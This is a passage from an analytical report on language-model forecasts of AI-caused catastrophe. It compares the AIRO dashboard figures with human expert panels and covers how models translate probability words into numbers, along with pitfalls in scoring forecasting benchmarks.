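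AIRO also covers smaller harms from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI systems. A harm can reach a given threshold through deaths, illness or economic damage, and the institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion. A high probability at one of these levels may therefore reflect expected financial losses more than expected deaths. The economist and columnist Tim Harford sees an advantage in the smaller thresholds because people can observe such losses and might learn from them about the larger risks. But a model could forecast billion-dollar cyberattacks well and have no skill at forecasting events that would kill 800 million people.

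### How firm the AIRO figures are

For 2050, the four models' forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The other two models must therefore have answered between about 4.5% and 7.5%, so three models were fairly close together and Claude Opus 5 was far below them. The mean would be about 5.3%.

With only four forecasters, the choice of models matters a good deal. The institute picks the highest scorers on a capability index, so the group will change as companies release new models. If a model that rates the risk at 2% replaces one that rated it at 6%, the headline figure can fall without any change in the world. And if these models vary between runs as much as Kauk's did, a change of one percentage point from week to week means very little. Anyone using AIRO to track danger over time would do well to follow each model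 separately and to compare weeks that used the same models.

In the *Financial Times* of 23 September 2026, Harford put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2030 figure agrees with the institute's 0.47%, but the 2050 figure is lower than its 6%. A weekly update may have lowered the institute's forecast before the article appeared, or the article may be wrong. Harford's figure for catastrophe from any cause by 2050, 8.5%, matches the institute's launch value, which makes an update a slightly less likely explanation. The safest figure to cite is 6%, with its date.

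The models also make conditional forecasts. Each model first predicts the top ECI score six months ahead. The median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then estimates the risk again, assuming the score will be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under this assumption, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

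That factor is one of AIRO's weaker numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the institute had tested models on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. Forecasting specialists at the institute expected gradual improvement but would not guess whether current models were better or worse at conditional questions than an average smart person. Even a good conditional forecast would not show that faster progress causes the extra risk, because high scores might come with other changes that raise the risk themselves, such as larger investments or weaker regulation.

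As validation, the institute cites ForecastBench, its benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions, on which it says an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. Those questions have known outcomes, so the result supports the 2050 forecasts only if the same skill applies to them.

### Human forecasts of the same events

The Forecasting Research Institute has put very similar questions to people. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The survey used essentially the same definition of a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts also answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical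 tasks.

The 2022 tournament provides an older comparison for 2100. Hadshar gives its size as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from various fields. The medians for catastrophe from AI appear in Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?*

| Median forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
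| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | | | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | | | 2.13% |

The probabilities from AIRO's models are three times as high as the current expert panel's for 2050 and about 2.5 times as high for 2100. But for both dates, they are close to the experts' estimates for a scenario of rapid AI progress. Perhaps both sets of estimates imply a largely similar level of danger from advanced AI, and the models' are higher because they are based on its earlier arrival.

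AI's share of all catastrophic risk also suggests that the models' answers resemble the experts' forecasts for rapid progress. Dividing AIRO's two medians gives a share of about 70% for 2050. The median panel expert attributes 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. The figures for 2030 fit less well, because the models' 0.47% is only half of the experts' 1% under rapid progress. Having the models forecast under the same two scenarios would test this directly. If their answers were close to the experts' in both, expectations about the pace of AI would explain most of the gap.

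Human estimates of the risk by 2100 range from 2.13% to 12%, depending on whom the institute asked and when, so they don't provide a fixed standard either. The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants could not have known how quickly language models would develop. Its experts were also an unusual group. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the report as saying that about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another comment gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been those most willing to take such scenarios seriously.

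The answer format can matter even more. According to the same discussion, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower in odds than in percentages. An institute employee, speaking for himself, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter suspected that the examples shown with the odds question, many of them very unlikely events, lowered the answers more than the odds format did. In either case, comparing people with models is fair only if both were given the same format and examples. The "1 in N" runs in the protocol above test models for a similar effect.

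### Why one project gets 10% and the other 0.47%

| | Kauk | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Death of at least 10% of the population |
| Deadline | None | Six months ahead to 2100 |
| Web research | None | Each model searches and reads sources |
| Models | 241, from 33 developers | Four, from two developers |
| Aggregation | Median of the models' averages over five runs | Median of four models |
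| Main result | 10.0% | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |

The deadline is the most important difference. AIRO's forecasts rise from 0.01% to 12.3% when only the deadline changes, and the forecast for 2100 is already higher than Kauk's median. The gap between 10% and 0.47% could therefore arise even if the same models had answered both questions, so it does not show that web research lowers models' estimates or that Kauk's prompt raised them.

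AIRO's catastrophe question includes disasters that most people survive, which should make its figures higher than those in Kauk's survey. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert considered a catastrophe four times as likely as extinction. But AIRO's question excludes a takeover in which few people die, which would count as disempowerment in Kauk's survey. It also requires AI to be the proximate cause, so a pandemic that terrorists create with a chatbot's advice might not qualify. These two restrictions should lower AIRO's figures. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so arithmetic alone cannot convert one project's figures into the other's.

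The choice of models probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. AIRO uses some of the most capable models available, and the expensive models in Kauk's survey gave estimates above 10%. If AIRO's four models follow that pattern, their estimates on Kauk's question would also exceed 10%.

A model that searches the web for AI risk may find the expert panel's 2% for 2050 and lower its forecast, or it may find reports of recent accidents and raise it. It may also find last week's AIRO figures, in which case each week's forecasts would partly repeat the previous week's. AIRO's agreement or disagreement with human experts is hard to interpret because the models can look up what the experts said.

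The choice between mean and median matters least. The two are almost identical for Kauk's models and differ by less than one percentage point for AIRO's 2050 forecast. Both differences are far too small to explain a factor of twenty.

An experiment could settle much of this by putting both Kauk's question and AIRO's dated questions to the same four models on the same day, with and without web access, and running each combination ten times. Comparing the runs with and without access would isolate the effect of research, and comparing the questions would isolate the effect of the event and the deadline. Kauk's entire survey cost about $35, so the runs without web access would be cheap, though research by four leading models would cost more.

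### What agreement among models shows

The mean answer from Kauk's 241 models is 10.2%, with a standard error of 0.3 points (the standard deviation divided by the square root of 241). The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 9.6% to 10.8%. This narrow interval describes only the average answer of models like these to Kauk's question, and would be the same whether the true risk were 1% or 40%.

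Agreement among forecasters is evidence of accuracy to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each model's estimate is off by some amount, that these errors are equally large on average, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Then averaging n models reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent forecasters would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is 0, the 241 models are equivalent to 241 independent forecasters. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about two, and if ρ is 0.9, barely more than one. Nobody can measure ρ for extinction, because that would require knowing the true probability. But it is probably high, because the 33 developers supplied more than seven models each on average, many of them closely related, and developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods afterwards.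 Kauk himself says that the answers are not independent judgments.

The narrow spread of the models' answers also does not show that they are accurate. If every model relied on the same mistaken argument and overstated the risk by nine points, their answers would be just as close together. The researchers' answers range from 0% to 70%, which at least shows that many of them must be badly wrong. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among people. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets 8%, 10% and 12% might take the later answers as confirmation of the first, when they may add almost no evidence.

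The models' agreement gives a baseline of around 10% for this question, and a new model would rarely differ from it by more than a few points. If a new model averaged 40% or 0.1% over many runs, the difference would be far too large to dismiss as noise, and it would be worth finding out what in the model's training produced it.

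## Reading words such as "unlikely" as numbers

Models often answer questions about extinction in words, and someone has to convert those words into numbers before comparing them with anything else. This involves both the probability that a model or a person assigns to a phrase such as "unlikely" and the phrase that a model uses for a probability such as 5%. A model can handle one direction well and the other badly. It might assign 20% to "unlikely", much as people do, and still use the word for everything from 1% to 45%. Or it might choose its phrases sensibly but assign odd numbers to them when asked what they mean.

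### Human readers and fixed scales

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, had meant a chance of about 65%. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what chance they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

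Kent proposed a table with five steps between impossible and certain. The lowest was "almost certainly not", which meant 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. He also wanted writers to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. Some colleagues laughed at the table and others objected to it on principle, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

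Later research mostly supports his worry. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* concludes from several reviews that individuals use such phrases fairly consistently but differ a lot from each other, although some studies dispute that individuals are consistent. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) tested 18 phrases, both from words to numbers and from numbers to words, and found that the results agreed closely. Disagreement between people therefore seems to be a much bigger problem than inconsistency within one person. The probabilities people assign to opposite phrases also don't necessarily add up to 100%. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% on average and "quite unlikely" at 11%, rather than the 21% that symmetry would require.

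Some institutions now assign numerical ranges to these words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–1%. The American intelligence standard, ICD 203, defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%, so a reader needs to know which scale the writer used. Many readers ignore both scales. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's readings of the IPCC's terms agree poorly with the official ranges, and that giving them the conversion table helps only slightly. Readers also tend to overestimate low probabilities.

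Readers are more likely to interpret a probability phrase as intended when its numeric range appears in the same sentence. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of presenting the ICD 203 ranges to 924 people. With the range in brackets after the phrase, readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time on average, against 32% with no guidance. Tables and pop-up notes did not help much.

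### The numbers models attach to phrases

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to express eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain", as whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times for each phrase. The researchers compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models' numbers ranked the phrases in the same order as people's did, and were almost the same for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For other phrases, the models' numbers were generally higher. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, though the human average combines readers who take the word to mean something near zero with readers who take it to mean something near 50. There was weak evidence that the gap between the models and people was about two points larger for negative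 words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

Asking for an explanation did not reliably fix the bias. It usually made each model's answers steadier, but it also moved the models further apart. A few models gave badly wrong answers. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, sometimes reversed the scale when asked for an explanation, and in one run put "impossible" at 90%. The researchers also did not find that larger models were reliably free of the inflation. However, the human averages are several decades old, so part of the gap may come from changes in how people use these words.

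These tests presented each phrase without an event. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, which found that models give a phrase a higher number when they rate the accompanying statement as true than when they rate it as false. The effect was much larger in models than in people. A model that summarises a report calling extinction "unlikely" may therefore mix the report's estimate with its own.

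Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, give much stranger values for GPT-4o, including 35.5% for "very likely" and 0% for "likely". They had the model answer science questions using such phrases, then fitted the numbers that best predicted which answers were correct, rather than asking it what the phrases meant. A low value therefore means that answers containing the phrase were often wrong, or that the phrase was too rare for a stable estimate. This method may detect unreliable answers well, but it needs known outcomes, which extinction questions lack.

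### The phrases models choose for numbers

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They simulated predictions with ten probabilities from 5% to 95%, each at ten levels of certainty. For each of the 100 combinations, they gave a model 100 simulated estimates to describe with one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty. They repeated this ten times at each of ten temperatures, with six cover stories that included floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations.

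Consistency here is the share of pairs of repeated answers that agree. Calibration has an unusual definition, which differs from the agreement between probabilities and frequencies discussed so far. The researchers take every pair of cases that a model described with different phrases and check whether the stronger phrase went with the higher probability, counting ties as half. They then multiply by a penalty for unused phrases:

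Score = (share of pairs in the right order) × (log w / log 7)

Here w is the number of phrases the model used. A model that called everything below 50% "unlikely" and everything above 50% "likely" would never put a pair in the wrong order, but it would score only log 2 / log 7, or 0.36. A model that used all seven phrases in the right order would score a perfect 1, even if it called 45% "likely" and 65% "virtually certain".

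| Model | Likelihood calibration | Likelihood consistency | Uncertainty calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues concede that the penalty may be unfair to models that deliberately avoid extreme language about subjects such as cancer. A model that followed the IPCC scale exactly would also score at most 0.83 (log 5 / log 7), because it would use only five of the seven phrases. The IPCC reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for probabilities below 1% and "virtually certain" for those above 99%, and the experiment included no probabilities in either range. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 by using all seven phrases in at least some runs, so it must have applied "exceptionally unlikely" to a probability of about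 5% or more, which a reader who knew the IPCC scale would take to be below 1%.

The penalty also complicates the result on temperature. Raising the temperature improved most models' calibration slightly but made the models much less consistent in how they described identical cases. The added randomness makes a model pick its rarer phrases more often, which increases w, so some of the improvement in calibration may come from the scoring. Still, temperature hardly affected GPT-5.4, which came first even when the researchers removed the penalty.

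All the models except DeepSeek R1 7B scored lower for uncertainty than for likelihood. All nine mostly described uncertainty with moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the data showed. Giving them the exact likelihood and level of certainty did not help, which suggests that they have trouble choosing the words and not just reading the data. Scoring uncertainty by the variance of the predictions raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. If a model calls its own extinction estimate "somewhat uncertain", readers can probably learn very little from the phrase.

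The two 2026 studies reach opposite conclusions about how readers will misjudge the probabilities models express in words. Petridis and colleagues expect people to underestimate them, because models attach higher numbers to the same words. That follows only if a model uses each word for the same probabilities it assigns when interpreting it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared models' word choices with expert ranges, all nine models tended to choose phrases that were too strong for the probability, which would lead readers to overestimate it. GPT-5.4's phrases were too strong by only 0.01 on average, and its average error regardless of direction was 0.08. For most of the other models, this error was between 0.24 and 0.41. The studies used largely different models and different human standards, so both findings may be right, but no single correction could be safe for every model.

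### What readers take from the prose

Readers also draw conclusions from the rest of the answer around the phrase. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people read models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probability, computed from the probabilities it assigned to possible words of its reply.

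The model's internal probability was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanation gave the correct answer a higher probability 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the exam questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Readers gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal probability. In that subset, readers' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, though usually not as closely as the internal probability did.

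The models in these experiments are old, and the readers were judging answers to factual questions rather than forecasts. But a chatbot asked about extinction may well write several paragraphs to accompany its estimate, and the length alone could make a reader more confident in the estimate.

### When the probability is small

Suppose three models put the probability of extinction from AI this century at 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%. A government might think 5% a good reason to restrict an entire industry and 0.05% a reason to pay for some research and monitoring. Ordinary language barely distinguishes between the three. Duan and colleagues combined earlier studies into a table of average human readings for 115 phrases, which includes these:

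| Phrase | Average human reading |
|---|---|
| Non-negligible chance | 60% |
| Can't rule out entirely | 36.5% |
| Small chance | 29% |
| Unlikely | 19.8% |
| Very unlikely | 11.6% |
| Almost impossible | 8% |
| Remote | 7% |
| Highly improbable | 5.2% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The table has no entries between 5.2% and zero. Adding "very" to "unlikely" lowers the average reading by about two-fifths. If every further "very" did the same, a writer would need seven of them to get down to 0.5% and about eleven to reach 0.05%. The averages exaggerate the problem somewhat, since a few high answers can pull up the average for a phrase that most people read as 1% or 2%. But a writer who cannot tell which kind of reader will see the report still risks being misread.

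The value for "non-negligible chance" comes from only 27 ratings and is close to the 65.5% for "likely". People who write about existential risk generally use "non-negligible" for far smaller probabilities. The word means that a probability is large enough to matter, which depends on what is at stake. A 0.1% chance of extinction is arguably large enough, for example, although a 0.1% chance of rain is not. Two people could therefore agree that the risk is "non-negligible" even if their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

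The subject can also change how people read a phrase. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same words as a higher probability when the consequences were severe, and as a lower one when the event was rare. Extinction would be both severe and unprecedented, so it is hard to predict whether readers will interpret a phrase about it as a higher or lower probability than they otherwise would.

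AIRO's forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI are 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. A model describing these forecasts in words could correctly call both "very unlikely" by the IPCC's definition, but readers would not learn that the second probability is about 13 times the first.

| Step | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's number | 0.47% | 6% |
| Model's phrase | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
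| Average reader's number | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Reader's number divided by model's | 25 | 1.9 |

The 2050 forecast is about thirteen times the 2030 one, but the reader can no longer see any difference. If the 2030 forecast were described as "highly improbable", the average reader would take it to mean 5.2%, which is still eleven times too high. A more cautious phrase could mislead readers further. Duan and colleagues cite research showing that people who meet several probability phrases in one statement tend to average them. Readers would then take "unlikely, but a non-negligible chance" to mean about 40%, the midpoint between 19.8% for "unlikely" and 60% for "a non-negligible chance".

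### A test from number to phrase and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested both directions together by giving each model a number from 0 to 100, asking for a phrase, and then asking in a separate query for the number that matched the phrase. Over 150 trials per model, GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B missed by 27.7, more than the 25 it would have missed by if it had answered 50 every time. Smaller models usually did worse than larger ones in the same family.

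A model that uses only a few different numbers can't avoid some error. If it gives k different replies, its average miss is at least 25/k points. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers, so its minimum was 1.7 points, and the rest of its error came from inconsistency or poorly spaced replies. The test used only whole numbers, so it didn't cover estimates such as 0.5%. A typical miss of 4.5 points is tolerable in the middle of the scale but would make an estimate that small meaningless.

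A version for existential-risk questions has to allow decimals and measure ratios instead of points:

1. Obtain the model's number for a dated extinction question, using the median of ten separate runs. Call it a.
2. Ask the same question in ten new conversations, but request a single word or short phrase and no number.
3. Give each phrase back in another new conversation that does not mention extinction, and ask what probability it represents, with as many decimal places as necessary. Call the median b.
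4. Compute the disagreement, |log₁₀(a/b)|. A result of 0 is perfect agreement, 0.3 is a factor of two and 1 is a factor of ten. If either median is zero, report both numbers without computing the ratio.
5. As a control, start from 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% with no event attached. Ask for a phrase for each number, then ask for a number for each phrase in a new conversation.
6. Look up the phrases from step 2 in a table of human readings, to estimate what a person would take from them.

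Suppose a model answers 0.5% in step 1 and "very unlikely" in step 2, and translates that phrase as 8% in step 3. The disagreement is log₁₀(16), or 1.2. If the control numbers all come back as about 8% too, the model's phrases are too coarse for small probabilities, and its verbal answers about extinction can't be turned into usable numbers. If the control numbers come back nearly unchanged, the model can express small probabilities in words but gives a different estimate when the question asks for words. Neither answer should then count as the model's estimate until someone finds out why they differ.

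## Scoring models on forecasts that resolve

Thousands of ordinary questions about elections, prices or wars resolve, so researchers can use them to test how well a model's probabilities match events. Several test designs make the model look better than it is, and most of the well-known results concern accuracy, which depends on both calibration and discrimination.

### Running the test

The questions have to resolve after the model's training data ends, or the model may remember the answers. In a live test, researchers record the forecasts and then wait for the outcomes. In a backtest, the outcomes already exist, and researchers try to limit the model to what people knew on some earlier date. A backtest can give results in an afternoon instead of months, but it is much easier to get wrong.

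A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to forecast the base rate, the share of questions in the set that resolved "yes", for every question. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The models had no access to web search or market prices. On about 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, the base rate had a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% better. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is worse than the base rate.

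The market price is a harder baseline to beat because it reflects the beliefs of traders with money at stake. Skilled human forecasters are another hard baseline, though they are expensive to recruit. Li and colleagues used neither, so their result shows that the Claude models had some information about the events, but it doesn't show how much more they could have had.

The researcher then draws a calibration curve by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and plotting the share of events that happened in each group against the group's average stated probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. Each point needs an error bar because, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the observed share in a group of n forecasts with an average probability of p has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n).

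*Winning by Peeking* (2026) plots a calibration curve for the prices of 178 Polymarket questions in ten groups. In the worst group, 33 questions had prices of 20% to 30%, but only 12% of them resolved "yes". The gap is only 1.7 times the standard error of 7.5 points. With ten groups, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large in at least one of them about one time in three.

Researchers usually compute a bootstrap interval for the overall score. Thousands of times, they draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute the score. They then report the range covering the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, they do the same with the difference between the models' scores on the same questions, so that the difficulty of the questions cancels out. Using this method, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than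 the older Opus 4.1, by 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017.

### Outcomes that leak

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a backtest can reveal the answers. In one, a model that knows the date of the test can infer the answer without any information about the event. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because its outcome is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "no" is the only answer that anyone could have confirmed by 2025. At least 3.8% of questions in a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 had this flaw. Researchers can avoid it by keeping only questions for which either answer could be known by the date of the test.

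Web search is a bigger problem. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but site owners update old pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Search rankings can also leak later information. When they searched for "wuhan" and excluded everything after 2018, the city's Institute of Virology ranked high in the results, probably because the rankings reflected what people looked for during the pandemic.

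*Hindcast* (2026) has the model search an archive frozen at the forecast date, so it can't see pages published later. However, it sets that date to the day before each market closes, when the outcome of many questions is probably already fairly clear. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model forecasts next year's events.

The date when a model's training data ends is also uncertain. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that the cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Biden and Xi to 15 November. That date may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions that resolve after the model's release.

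Li and colleagues tried to leave such a gap but used June 2025 as the boundary for all their models. Their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, so at least 480 of the 1,152 questions they count as new to it resolved before its training data ended. Sonnet's score of 0.189 was within the range of the other Claude models' scores, so the error probably made little difference. For Opus 4.6, the error affected only about 50 questions.

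### Questions that share a cause

Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions about a papal election, one for each cardinal. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% has an expected calibration error of zero. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration error is higher, at about 0.01, but her Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. A single event decides all 100 questions, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent questions would.

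Real question sets have the same problem in a milder form. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the election of November 2024. A careful forecaster in September 2024 would have averaged over both results. A model that assumed one candidate would win had roughly an even chance of outscoring that forecaster on most of those questions at once. If researchers test dozens of models, the top scorer may well be one that assumed a particular outcome and happened to be right.

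An ordinary bootstrap treats every question as independent, so its confidence interval is too narrow when questions are related. Resampling whole groups of related questions gives a more realistic interval. Testing over several separate periods also helps, because a lucky guess about one election doesn't raise a model's score in the next period.

Models' errors are also correlated with one another. Li and colleagues measured the correlation between different models' squared errors across questions. Among the four Claude models, it was 0.53 on questions that resolved before 2025 and 0.75 on later ones. Some of this correlation arises because surprising outcomes increase every model's error. Even so, it is another reason to give little weight to agreement between models on extinction.

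### Copied prices and selective question sets

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the platform's current probability for each, so a system can score well by repeating that probability. *Not So Fast*, by the superforecaster company Good Judgment, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

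*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, calculates that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50 points. The institute's own baseline models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus could test, 442 were significantly worse than the displayed price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

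A model that scores well on resolved forecasts by copying accurate market prices could not do the same on existential-risk questions, because no market price for extinction is as reliable. It would have only published opinions to copy.

The choice of questions can also distort a score. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count from ForecastBench's 2024 paper in which half of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency. Researchers who generate questions from old news reports get mostly events that happened, because newspapers rarely report that nothing did. These questions can also be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as one about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

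The mix of topics may affect the average score more than the choice of model does. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while the four Claude models' overall scores differed by less than 0.01. Only 34 of the questions were about geopolitics, though, so the score for that topic is a rough estimate.

### Accuracy compared with skilled people

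In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the benchmark's questions come from the prediction platforms, and a program generates the other half, called "dataset questions", from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. Entrants may use search, extra training and combinations of models. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

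The Forecasting Research Institute's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% (p = 0.41) for Cassi's system and between 14% and 16% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it, since a small or noisy sample would also give high values. The institute says that the intervals overlap a lot and fit parity better than a win for AI.

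The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, and the institute compares them with newer systems by adjusting each score for question difficulty. On platform questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price. Dominus reproduced the calculation in August. On their 57 resolved platform questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220. The difference between the two is small relative to their 95% intervals, which were −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi.

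Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It has a commercial reason to object, but its point about teams seems fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Parity on ForecastBench also gives only indirect support to AIRO, the institute's dashboard of catastrophe forecasts, because the systems the institute names come from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind, while AIRO's four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cassi's ensemble may contain some of the same models, but it combines them with a good deal of other software.

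Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, called FutureEval, in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions during the same months. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden so that the bots can't copy them. Metaculus reported 99 shared questions in the spring 2026 tournament. It combined the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, into a team and compared that team's forecasts with the professionals'. The professionals led by 20 points per question a year earlier and by 1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% interval for the 2026 result from 4.87 points ahead to 2.37 behind.

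*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer, with a two-sided p of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But that p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the data are consistent with a true lead of about 6 points for either side. The summer estimate is also less precise than the spring one. In the individual rankings, the professionals still took the top four places.

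An AI system won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang worked on the winning bot for less than 150 hours and beat four well-funded startups. An earlier cup had about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck plays a large part. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and all the questions resolve within four months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the AI startups, compares such results to exhibition matches.

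All three competitions measure accuracy. A system could match superforecasters on the Brier score with worse calibration if it was better at telling which events would happen. The competition results therefore don't show whether events that a model gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

### Calibration of recent models

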